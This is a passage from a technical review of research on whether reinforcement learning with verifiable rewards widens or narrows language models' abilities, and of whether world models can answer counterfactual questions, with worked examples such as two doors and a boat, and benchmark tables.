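Yet hard problems improved on average, whereas simple sharpening predicts that easy problems improve and hard ones decline. The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems the base model could solve on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. For example, the base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

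Such a split lowers pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. Two problems with a 1 per cent success rate each have a pass@256 of about 0.92. If training moves one to 2 per cent and the other to zero, their average pass@256 is about 0.50. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found both gains and losses. GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent, so the net figure leaves out most of the change.

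### Where in an answer the change occurs

Researchers have also looked for sharpening inside the model and within single solutions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on school arithmetic. They planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operation, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's internal activations. If RLVR improved the model's grasp of arithmetic, one might expect errors to become easier to detect.

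The main probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but near chance on the intermediate steps. Training had changed how the model produced its answer more than how it represented the steps before it.

This is only limited evidence for sharpening. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so any earlier changes were not measured. Pass@1 rose by 3.3 points over the remaining steps, which leaves little improvement for a probe to explain. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, or about three problems out of 128. The model therefore showed sharpening without the reversal, because it became more reliable and did not solve fewer problems within 256 attempts.

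Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the number game Countdown because a program can list every valid solution to a puzzle. This let them measure coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 samples. They also grouped solutions by their opening, the first number and operation. In one run on a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 5 to 29 per cent between training steps 50 and 275, while coverage fell from 34 to 11 per cent.

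The model had mostly stopped generating the openings of the missing solutions, but it could still finish the solutions when given those openings. At step 275, it completed a solution with a particular opening, such as "4 ×", in 1.8 per cent of free samples. When the prompt supplied the opening, the rate was 21.2 per cent, up from 11.3 per cent at step 50. Some 28 openings no longer appeared in the free samples by step 275, but the model completed 53 per cent of its attempts when Zhou and Li supplied them.

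So training improved the model's calculations while narrowing its choice of where to begin. Liu's theorem does not cover this kind of improvement. Reach fell from its early peak at step 50 but remained above that of the untrained model, which rarely produced a validly formatted answer. Pass@256 was 23 per cent before training and 39 per cent at step 275.

The narrowing is not inevitable either. Zhou and Li also examined OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters that went through SFT and then preference training before RLVR. RLVR raised its pass@1 from 51 to 61 per cent and its pass@64 from 78 to 83 per cent, and only modestly reduced the variety of its opening calculations. In longer mathematics problems, however, a good start may not be enough. Yang took problems on which trained models were stuck on a wrong answer and gave the models up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct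 reasoning. The models stayed stuck on most of them.

### Harder problems and new strategies

Repeated sampling shows whether a model can reach an answer, but not how the problem differs from those it was trained on. *OMEGA* tested models on harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine separately trained skills, and problems that need a new strategy. It found little transfer from the separate skills to their combination. Its GRPO runs used 1,000 training problems and a 7-billion-parameter model.

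*OMEGA* found that the model generalised best to harder versions of the problems it was trained on, but the gains varied greatly by subject and shrank at difficulty levels further from the trained ones. After training on the two lowest levels, the model improved by 53 points on harder logic puzzles, almost as much as the 61 points it gained at the trained levels. In geometry, it gained 8 points on harder problems and 31 at the trained levels. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6 to 10 per cent, while accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 per cent even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

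Training helped much less when problems required a new strategy. In one pair of tasks, the training problems involve counting how many words can be made from a few letters, and counting case by case works well. The test problems have so many cases that it is better to count every arrangement and subtract the invalid ones. On tests of this type, accuracy after training was often zero. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On a matrix problem, the base model already scored 70 per cent on the test version. Training lowered that score by 30 points while raising accuracy on the familiar version by 56, because the model had learned to favour a method that, by design, does not work on the test version.

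These results come from briefly training a small model in 2025, so they don't establish a limit on what larger runs can achieve. But they show that "out-of-distribution" covers cases with opposite outcomes. Training that makes it harder for a model to change methods can still transfer well to problems that need more of the same reasoning.

### Training that stays near its starting point

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer the most direct attempt to reconcile the two views. Primacy bias is the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned first. They argue that RLVR usually makes such small changes that the trained model behaves almost like a straight-line extension of the base model:

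f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the model's output, θ₀ the base model's weights and θ the trained weights. In this "lazy" regime, training reuses the base model's existing features and hardly builds new ones, so it progresses faster when those features suit the task better.

To test this, Nguyen and colleagues compared public models with their straight-line approximations, using a measure of difference that is zero when two models give identical predictions. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for two trained by SFT. The comparison isn't well matched, because the SFT models learned from very different data. A model close to its approximation can also behave quite differently from the base model, since a small change in weights can turn a rare answer into a common one.

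In a small, more controlled experiment, they trained an image-recognition network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Reinforcement learning shrank the coverage of this pretrained network but not that of a randomly initialised one. Training the pretrained network mainly on rare digits helped at first, then made it forget the common ones.

Nguyen and colleagues next trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on easy mathematics problems, hard ones, or the full set. The table gives pass@128, in per cent, after 512 steps.

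| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems produced little visible progress, but it preserved or slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training on easy problems narrowed it. When the hard-only run continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve others, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the average.

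This may explain why studies of unfamiliar tasks sometimes report new abilities while studies of mathematics report shrinkage. If the base model solves almost nothing, it has little to forget, and any new success raises pass@k. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such a task, and their results come from single training runs. With a Llama model, training only on hard problems beat training on the full set but still fell below the base model on two of the three benchmarks. Their "hard" set also excluded every problem that an earlier RLVR run had failed to learn, so it contained only problems within the model's reach.

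The account fits well with the slow decline in Yue and colleagues' run, and with the rise in pass@256 when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems on which eight attempts had failed. It also fits the navigation experiment, in which reinforcement learning preserved an ability that SFT destroyed.

Other results fit less well. Pass@256 rose on school arithmetic in Bangera and Gupta's model, even though that subject is well trained. Yang's SFT model kept its lead at every k, although SFT is supposed to move a model further and cause more forgetting. Difficulty alone can't explain why two problems with the same base success rate ended up at 82 per cent and zero. Unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee a gain either, as *OMEGA*'s new-strategy problems show.

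This account is also in tension with the zero-advantage argument. Unfamiliar tasks leave little to forget, but they also produce the most groups without a single success. The best tasks for learning something new should therefore be those where the base model occasionally succeeds, or where related, easier problems can help it reach that point.

### What a world model should do with an unseen action

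Suppose a language world model is trained with RLVR on a log in which visitors only turn a door's key or push the door. The model is then asked what happens when a visitor kicks the door. The correct prediction is that the door opens and the frame splits. Before RLVR, the model gave that prediction once in 50 samples and usually predicted that the door would open and nothing else would change.

If RLVR mainly sharpens the base model, the trained model should do better on kicks only where the base model's usual prediction was already right. In this case the usual prediction was wrong, and no logged transition rewards predicting a split frame. Thousands of rewards for "the door opens and nothing else changes" may instead make the correct prediction even rarer. The base model should then be more likely to produce it at least once when both models are sampled many times. Wu and colleagues found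 the same reversal in their own world models. Zhou and Li's results suggest testing whether the trained model still has the knowledge by starting its prediction with "the frame" and checking whether it completes the prediction correctly.

If RLVR teaches a general procedure, such as working out which objects an action affects and updating only those, the trained model should apply it to the kick. Its advantage over the base model should then persist at large k and extend to actions for which the base model almost never gave the right outcome. The evidence from language models makes this more plausible if the kick works like a harder push than if it needs a different line of reasoning.

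If the primacy-bias account is right, the result depends on which transitions make up most of the training data. A log full of easy key turns should mostly strengthen predictions the model already makes. A log with many surprising outcomes could improve predictions about kicks, but long training on it might make predictions about key turns worse. These changes could cancel out in an average over all actions, so kicks and key turns need separate scores, each compared with the base model's at several values of k.

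## Whether a world model can say what another action would have done

A world model might predict the results of kicking a door as accurately as those of turning a key, yet still be unable to determine whether a kick would have opened the door on a particular past occasion. The usual method is to give the model the same history with a different action and see what it predicts. Many developers treat the result as a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on that occasion. Critics reply that it answers only the interventional question of what tends to happen when that action is taken after such a history, and that logged data alone cannot settle the counterfactual question, however accurate the model becomes.

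### The case that a good prediction is enough

Developers of several world models describe their output as counterfactual. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that Vista, a driving model trained on 1,740 hours of video, can "predict the counterfactual consequences caused by abnormal actions". Google DeepMind (2024) used the phrase "generating counterfactuals" for Genie 2, which produces different videos from the same starting frame when a player takes different actions. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) apply the word to text prompts that change the weather or add a character, which widen the range of "what if" scenarios for training agents. Waymo (2026) gives the example of checking whether its car could safely have driven on in a situation where it yielded.

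An agent practising inside Genie needs varied and plausible experience that doesn't have to match any real event, so interventional forecasts are enough. Waymo's example, by contrast, is about one particular situation, and the answer may depend on what the other driver was about to do.

The claim is correct without qualification when the model sees everything relevant and the environment is deterministic. In general, an environment computes

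next state = F(state, action, hidden disturbance)

If there is no hidden disturbance, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. When an agent in a text game drops a dirty dish, a model that has learned the rules can predict what cleaning it would have done. Knowing that the agent dropped the dish doesn't improve the prediction, so the interventional and counterfactual answers are the same. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which makes the most detailed case against the developers' claim, exempts deterministic dynamics from its main impossibility theorem.

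A good predictor can still recover the average effect of an action when there is a hidden disturbance. Training to minimise squared error pushes a model towards predicting the average logged outcome for each history and action. That average equals the average outcome of imposing the action if the log covers that action in that kind of state, and if whoever chose the logged actions used only information that the model also receives, plus independent chance. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the whole distribution of outcomes.

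Hidden physics does not by itself violate these conditions. A robot may not know a block's mass, but if the controller that chose the logged pushes didn't know it either, the choice of pushes did not depend on the mass. The log is biased when the choice of action depends on something the log omits, as when people pushed the door mostly in the morning, while the lock was loose. The same bias arises when a skipper feels an unrecorded current and steers against it.

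### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect good interventional knowledge in any capable agent, even one not trained as a world model. The paper considers agents that can pursue long sequences of subgoals and shows how to extract the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices alone.

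Suppose an experimenter wants to find the probability p that pressing a button turns on a light. The experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals, both of which involve pressing the button 100 times. One succeeds if the light comes on at most k times, and the other if it comes on more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter repeats the offer for different values of k. If the agent's choice switches at around k = 30, p is about 0.3.

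For an agent that handles sequences of up to n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With n = 51, δ = 0 and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. With p = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may encode almost no information about rare outcomes. A second theorem shows that agents that optimise only for the immediate next state need no world model.

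The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the guarantee for agents that randomise requires δ below one half. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

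However, the procedure recovers only the probability of each next state given a state and an action, which is interventional knowledge. Richens and colleagues write that simulating counterfactual trajectories takes "additional structural assumptions". An agent could be optimal for every goal in their theorem and still not know whether pressing a different button in one particular failed attempt would have turned on the light.

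### Two doors with the same log

An example with two doors shows why those assumptions are needed. Each door has a hidden lock that is in one of two conditions, each half the time, and visitors choose at random between using a key and pushing.

| | Half of the time | Other half of the time | If the key failed, would a push have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing door | Key and push both work | Neither works | Never (0%) |
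| Either-or door | Only the key works | Only a push works | Always (100%) |

At both doors, the key works half the time, and so does a push. Each row of a log records one attempt with one action, so the two doors' logs have the same statistics, even after a million rows. A perfect predictor gives a push a 50 per cent chance at either door. That is the right answer to the interventional question, but it is wrong at both doors for a visitor whose key has just failed.

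RLVR does not help here because identical logs produce identical rewards, so training does not favour the model of one door over the model of the other.

The log can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the key works 90 per cent of the time and a push 80 per cent. Both must then work on between 70 and 80 per cent of occasions. If the key has worked, the chance that a push would also have worked is between 70/90 and 80/90, or about 78 to 89 per cent. If the key has failed, which is the case people most often want explained, the chance can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

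Observing the outcomes of two actions under the same hidden condition would settle the matter. If the lock stays in the same condition for a minute, a visitor can push the door immediately after the key fails and see both outcomes. In a simulator, a matched fork provides the same evidence by running each action from a copy of the same state, including the hidden condition.

A planner that only wants the highest average success can ignore the difference between the doors, because key and push are equally good at both. The difference matters to someone deciding whether a change of action might do harm. Switching from key to push never changes the outcome at the all-or-nothing door, but at the either-or door it turns half of all attempts from failures into successes and the other half from successes into failures. Yang and colleagues point out that the probability of such harm, unlike the average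 effect, cannot be worked out from factual data.

### Why a better generative model does not help

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a continuous version of the same problem. Suppose the outcome under the old action equals a hidden number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one world the outcome under the new action is also U, and in another it is 1 − U. Each action's outcome is uniformly distributed in both worlds. But if the old action produced 0.9, the new one would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

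One might hope to avoid this with a model that represents the hidden disturbance explicitly. Many generative models draw random noise and transform it into an outcome, with a transformation T that depends on the action. If the transformation can be reversed, the model can work back from the observed outcome to the noise and then apply the transformation for the new action:

counterfactual = T_new( T_old⁻¹(observed outcome) )

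The paper proves that factual data cannot establish that this answer is right. If any relabelling G that preserves the noise distribution, such as replacing u with 1 − u, is applied only under the new action, the model computes T_new(G(u)) instead of T_new(u). Since G(u) has the same distribution as u, every predicted distribution and likelihood score stays the same. But replacing u with 1 − u changes the counterfactual answer from 0.9 to 0.1. The relabelling would cancel out if it applied under both actions, but the logged data cannot show that it does.

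Running a generative world model twice with the same random seed but different actions does not reliably show what the other action would have done. The two runs share their noise, but a given noise value may not stand for the same event, such as a gust of wind, under both actions. Whether it does depends on how the model learned to use noise during training.

### Pearl's three steps

The standard method for answering a counterfactual question comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps:

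1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden conditions from everything observed, including the outcome.
2. **Action:** replace the action that was taken with the alternative.
3. **Prediction:** work out what follows from the new action under the inferred conditions.

If the key fails at the all-or-nothing door, the lock is in the condition where nothing works, so a push would have failed too. But if the key fails at the either-or door, the lock is in the condition where only a push works, so a push would have succeeded.

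Simply giving a world model a different action skips abduction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, who checked driving models against replays in a simulator, describe a recording in which a car emerges from a side street after the moment where the alternative action begins. Asked what the camera would have shown had the driver accelerated, a model that sees only the earlier frames has no reason to include that car. In symbols, such a model estimates

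p(outcome | history, new action)

while the question concerns

p(outcome under the new action | history, what actually followed)

The same applies to Waymo's question about yielding. If the simulation starts from the moments before the decision and generates the rest, it shows what might happen in situations like that one. Judging the actual decision also requires using what the recording shows about the other driver.

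But Pearl's steps do not resolve the ambiguity about the two doors. Abduction and prediction both require knowing how the lock affects each action, and the log fits both accounts equally well. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as a trusted simulator, paired trials or an assumption about how the disturbance works.

### Correcting the prediction with the observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes an assumption that suits many physical systems and leads to a very simple method. It needs no counterfactual training data and no retraining:

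counterfactual estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the old action

To derive it, suppose that the action and the disturbance make separate contributions that add up:

outcome = m(action) + q(disturbance)

Both may also depend on the starting state, which is the same throughout. A model trained on the log predicts the average, m(action) + q̄, where q̄ is the mean contribution of the disturbance. Subtracting the prediction for the old action from the observed outcome leaves q − q̄, which is how far this event's disturbance departed from the average. Adding that to the prediction for the new action gives

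m(new) + q̄ + q − q̄ = m(new) + q

This is exactly the outcome the new action would have had under the same disturbance. Finding it requires knowing the disturbance's effect, but not what the disturbance was.

Take a boat whose position is given in metres east and north of its start. The model predicts (10, 0) for an eastward heading and (0, 10) for a northward one. The boat heads east and ends up at (8, 3), because a current has carried it 2 metres west and 3 metres north. The estimate for the northward heading is

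(8, 3) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (−2, 13)

If a slightly different current along the northern route would have carried the boat to (−2.2, 12.9), the estimate is off by about 0.2 metres, while the uncorrected prediction of (0, 10) is off by about 3.6 metres. Any error the model makes equally for both headings cancels out.

The method assumes which of the possible worlds is the real one, so it does not refute the impossibility theorem. In the door example, let 1 mean open and 0 mean shut. After a failed key, the estimate for a push is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the predicted result is that the push would also have failed. This prediction is always right at the all-or-nothing door and always wrong at the either-or door. In the world where the new action gives 1 − U, the method's estimate has four times the mean squared error of a forecast that ignores the observed outcome.

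### Why the assumption often holds for short movements

The argument for additivity is that separate forces take time to affect one another. For example, a boat's velocity at any instant is the sum of what its engine and the current contribute. The boat's heading changes the current's effect only by taking the boat to where the current is different.

Suppose the current averages zero over many trips, but on this trip it is 0.5 metres per second where the boat starts and strengthens by 10 per cent with each metre travelled. The alternative action makes the boat 2 metres per second faster. After one second the faster boat is 2 metres further on, and the current it has met is on average 0.05 metres per second stronger, which carries it an extra 0.05 metres. The correction leaves out this extra distance, which is a tenth of the 0.5 metres that the current contributed. If the step lasts half a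 second, the boat has less time to reach different water and less time to drift in it, so the omitted distance falls to a quarter, 0.0125 metres, while the current's contribution only halves.

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that the root-mean-square error for a step of duration h is at most 2Ch², where C measures how strongly the action and disturbance interact. The variation caused by the disturbance shrinks only in proportion to h, so the fraction of its variance left unexplained also falls as h². Both results assume accurate predictions of the averages and smooth dynamics in which the action and disturbance act separately. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a faster rate from unpaired factual data and one observed outcome.

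The theorem doesn't say how short a step must be for a given system. A useful measure is the interaction ratio:

ρ = variance of the action's effect across disturbances / variance of the outcome across disturbances

The correction is perfect when ρ is 0 and does more harm than good when ρ is above 1. In a boat simulation, ρ was 0.08 when the smallest eddies in the current were five boat lengths across and rose to 0.49 when they were just over one. How fast the current changed over time made almost no difference, because the changes were the same and came at the same moments for every heading.

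### Results in simulation

The paper tested the correction on camera images from simulated robots. The world models were joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a compact description of the next image rather than its pixels. A separate network translated these descriptions into physical quantities such as joint angles. Each simulator replayed the same event with a different action to show what would really have happened.

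The table shows the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explained, across three image encoders and four tasks: moving a robot hand, moving a robot arm, swinging a ball into a cup and carrying a glass of liquid.

| Method | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46 |
| True simulator, averaged over disturbances | 49–51 |
| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 7–44 |
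| World model with the correction | 86–96 |

The most informative comparison is with the true simulator, which had the physics and the full starting state but no information about which disturbance had occurred. A mediocre learned model with access to the outcome did much better. When the experimenters swapped in the outcome of a different disturbance, the score fell to between −15 and 6 per cent (a negative score is worse than always giving the average), so the gain came from information about the particular event.

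On a fifth task, which involved an underwater vehicle, the correction reached only 71 to 74 per cent with the same amount of data, and 90 to 94 per cent with sixteen times more. The true simulator, averaged over disturbances, scored 52 per cent. The main obstacle on this task was error in the model's estimate of how changing the action affects the outcome, which more factual data could reduce.

The paper also tested hindsight planning, in which a planner sees the outcome of one action and picks the action that would have reached a given goal in that same event. Success rates were 35 to 69 per cent with the correction and 9 to 25 per cent without it. A planner that used the true simulator but ignored the outcome succeeded 14 to 23 per cent of the time, and it always succeeded when it was also given the disturbance. With two more attempts at the same event, the corrected model succeeded 51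 to 97 per cent of the time.

The correction helped at later steps only if the disturbance persisted. Over three consecutive steps with a lasting fault, it raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When each step had a new disturbance, it changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points, because it adjusted for the model's own errors as if a lasting outside influence had caused them.

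These tests were designed to favour the method. The logged actions in the tested steps were random and covered the full range. Most of the disturbances were constant offsets to a command or force, and the experimenters scaled the disturbances to cause about half of the variation in outcomes. The results are good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often real robots satisfy those assumptions.

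### Where the correction fails

A disturbance that scales the command breaks the assumption, however short the step is. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80 per cent of its command on average, so the model predicts 8 metres for a command of 10 and 1.6 metres for a command of 2. In one event the motor delivers only half, so a command of 10 moves the vehicle 5 metres, and a command of 2 would have moved it 1 metre. The correction gives 5 + 1.6 − 8 = −1.4 metres for the command of 2, which would mean the vehicle moved backwards. The uncorrected prediction of 1.6 metres is much closer to the true value of 1 metre.

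Simulated robot hands with this kind of fault gave similar results. The models explained 41 to 42 per cent of the variance without the correction and −13 to 11 per cent with it, depending on the encoder and on whether the correction came before or after the translation into joint angles. The correction still helped when the fault was an equal mixture of scaling and offset.

In the motor example, we get the correct answer of 1 metre if we instead assume that a motor's performance has the same rank at every command. An outcome at the tenth percentile for the old command should then be at the tenth percentile for the new one. This assumption would fail for the either-or door, where the condition that is worst for the key is best for a push.

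Contact between objects causes a different failure. If a longer push would have moved a block 4 centimetres in half of all events and missed it in the rest, the average effect is 2 centimetres, and a correction based on that average is wrong by 2 centimetres every time. In a simulated block-pushing task, the correction explained 6, −16 and −44 per cent of the variance in three measures of the block's motion, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 36, 39 and 20 per cent. The correction used exact averages from the simulator, so a more accurate world model would not have solved the problem.

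Whether the correction helps also depends on how the outcome is measured. For the underwater vehicle, the correction was exact for the sine of the pitch angle but harmful for the cosine, which is the same whether the nose tips up or down by a given angle. Raw pixels also worked badly, since adding and subtracting images of a boat in different places leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy. The same difficulty arises for language world models, because a text record such as "door: open" has no obvious scale on which to add a correction. A model of such an environment therefore needs some other account of how the environment's hidden conditions work.

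Logged data can show signs of some of these problems. For example, if outcomes vary more under large commands than under small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But equal variation does not prove that the correction is safe, because the worlds with U and 1 − U also have equal variation.

### Inferring the hidden physics

*WhatIf* addresses the contact problem by carrying out Pearl's steps explicitly. Yang and colleagues designed it for robots that handle objects. The model uses the robot's observations, including the outcome, to infer hidden properties such as mass and friction, along with the random noise in the original event. It then determines which objects would touch under the new action and predicts the result using the same properties and noise.

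Suppose a gripper pushes a red block, which slides into a blue one. The model uses how far the blocks move to infer their masses and the friction between them. To predict what would have happened if the gripper had grasped the red block instead, the model removes the collision and keeps the inferred masses. To predict the result of a harder push, it keeps the collision and makes it stronger.

*WhatIf* also starts from the observed outcome and adds the difference between two predictions. Both predictions use the properties inferred for that event, whereas the JEPA correction uses averages over all events. *WhatIf* can therefore predict that a longer push would have hit the block in one event and missed it in another. Any object that neither action affects keeps exactly its observed outcome.

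This flexibility depends on inferring the right properties and having the right mechanism. Yang and colleagues add a consistency check during training. The model generates a counterfactual outcome, infers the hidden conditions from it, and must then recover the original outcome under the original action. The check penalises a model whose inferred conditions change with the action, but it does not distinguish between the worlds with U and 1 − U. Given an outcome of 0.9, a model of the second world generates a counterfactual of 0.1, then recovers 0.9 and passes. Distinguishing the two worlds requires the built-in assumptions about objects and contacts, or paired simulator runs, which the method can also use for training.

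Yang and colleagues plan to test the model on cloned simulator states but report no results. *WhatIf* is therefore a reasonable proposal for cases where the simpler correction fails, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

*WhatIf* compares two plans by running both under the same sampled conditions, which is useful even if the inferred conditions are imperfect. If the results of the two plans have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, this method needs only a tenth as many simulations to reach the same precision as sampling conditions separately for each plan. How the model pairs outcomes across actions affects the estimated probability of harm but not the estimated average difference. The estimated probability of harm is therefore only as reliable as the model's account of the hidden conditions.

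### Missing actions are a separate problem

A log that lacks the action in question creates a different difficulty from a hidden disturbance, and either can occur without the other.

| | Action well covered by the log | Action missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| **No hidden disturbance** | The model can learn the answer from the log | The model must generalise, but a single trial would settle the answer |
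| **Hidden disturbance** | The model can learn the average effect, but one event requires a further assumption | The model must generalise, and one event still requires a further assumption |

The two doors belong in the lower left cell because their logs contain many keys and pushes. A text game with fixed rules and an untried verb belongs in the upper right. Wu and colleagues listed "counterfactual reasoning on OOD actions" as an open problem, which, read strictly, belongs in the lower right.

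The two problems also have different remedies. Collecting more varied actions fills gaps in coverage, and a model that generalises well, whether through RLVR or some other training, may manage without the extra data. Neither would reveal which of the two doors a visitor is standing at. Observing the results of both the key and a push under the same lock condition would identify the door, but would not show what a kick does. The log shows which actions are missing, but it cannot show that a disturbance acts separately from the action.

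Both problems affect the JEPA correction, which relies on the model to predict the effect of changing the action. If the log contains no northward headings and the model wrongly predicts (3, 7) for one, the boat estimate becomes (1, 10), which has the same error as the prediction, 3 metres in each direction. If the model barely responds to actions, it predicts nearly the same outcome for both headings, so the two predictions almost cancel and the correction places the boat near the observed outcome, around (8, 3), for any heading.

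## What reinforcement training adds to a world model in new environments

That correction needs a good prediction for the new action. Three studies give direct evidence on whether RL improves a world model's predictions. Wu and colleagues trained separate models of text games, web pages and robot video. Yu, Peng and colleagues trained language models that both predict and act (*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, 2026). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language world model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on seven kinds of computer environment. The studies held out very different things for testing.

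| Study | Environment | Reward | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 31 text games | Exact match, or a weighted score | 2,954 transitions from the same games |
| | Web pages | Overlap between predicted and real changes | 1% of about 7,000 samples |
| | Robot video | Image error | 1% of 87,212 recordings |
| Yu and colleagues | ALFWorld, household tasks in text | Closeness in meaning | Tasks, some of them in new rooms |
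| | τ²-Bench, customer service | Closeness in meaning, or word overlap | Tasks in the same three services |
| Zuo and colleagues | Seven kinds of computer environment | A language model's marks, plus rules | Data sources and, in one experiment, three whole domains |

None of the three deliberately withheld an action. Their tests may contain unseen actions by accident, but the scores do not separate them from familiar ones.

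### Text games: most of the gain came from actions that changed nothing

For the text games, Wu and colleagues started from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It got almost nothing right, so they first gave it SFT on 4,237 correct answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with RL, using either exact match or this weighted reward:

R = 0.1 × (share of all properties right) + 1 × (share of changed properties right) + 0.2 × (1 if the whole answer is right)

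They scored actions that changed the state separately from those that left it as it was. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| After SFT | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| After RL, exact match | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| After RL, weighted reward | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

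The overall scores imply that the state changed in about 41 per cent of the test cases. About 26 points of the 30-point overall gain from RL with the weighted reward therefore came from cases where the state stayed the same, and only 4 from cases where it changed.

The second column matters more for unseen actions. The model lists only the objects that an action changes, so when nothing changes, the right list is empty. A program that always gave an empty list would get the new state right in 59 per cent of the test cases without knowing what any action does, though full marks also require predicting the game's score and whether the task is finished. Recognising that an action will fail is a skill, but a high score on unchanged cases does not prove that a model has it. When the state changes, the model has to work out which objects the action affects and how.

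The large gain on unchanged cases also has a simpler explanation, which is that all the SFT examples came from cases where the state changed, so the model was never trained to answer "no change" before RL. The RL data included 5 unchanged cases for every 100 changed ones with the weighted reward, and 40 for every 100 with exact match. Adding a few unchanged cases to the SFT data might have produced much of the same improvement, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

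The 9.6-point gain on changed cases is about 116 more correct predictions out of roughly 1,210, too many to be chance. However, RL had more data, since the log contained up to about 11,000 changed cases and SFT used 4,237 examples. Adding an RL stage helped, but more SFT on the same transitions might have helped too.

The web results are weaker evidence about new environments. RL raised the graded score for predicted changes from 49.9 to 65.1 per cent, but on a test set of only about 70 samples. The training data also came from WebArena, the same set of websites on which Wu and colleagues then tested a web agent. The agent used the world model to compare three candidate actions at each step. Its success rate rose from 12.1 to 14.3 per cent overall but fell slightly on content management sites.

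### Robot video: little help with an untrained robot

The video model repeated itself in 48.6 per cent of its multi-step predictions, which is much like answering "no change". This was probably because about a fifth of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before. A few hundred RL updates cut the repetition rate to 9.9 per cent and reduced the mean squared error from 0.659 to 0.486 (both errors are multiplied by 100). Resampling the original model's predictions until one did not repeat reduced the error to 0.593. Avoiding repetition therefore explains a little over a third of the reduction in error, and the rest came from better predictions.

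Wu and colleagues then used the video models to test robot policies, which is the part of their work closest to unseen actions. They ran four policies inside each model and compared the robot's simulated success rate at opening or closing a drawer with its real success rate. Three were snapshots of one robot controller, RT-1, at different stages of training. The fourth, RT-1-X, is a related controller trained on data from many robots. Each simulated rate is a percentage of 90 runs.

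| Policy | Opening: real | Before RL | After RL | Closing: real | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, start of training | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| RT-1, 15% trained | 70.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 88.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5 | 48.9 | 62.2 | 92.6 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| RT-1-X | 51.9 | 18.8 | 33.3 | 74.1 | 56.7 | 71.1 |

RL cut the average gap between simulated and real success from 19.0 to 10.6 percentage points, but nearly all of this improvement came from the three trained policies. RL made almost no difference for the RT-1 snapshot from the start of training, whose actions are probably the least like the skilled demonstrations in the log and so the least familiar to the world model. This snapshot never closed a drawer in reality, but it closed 18 of 90 in the original world model and 17 of 90 after RL.

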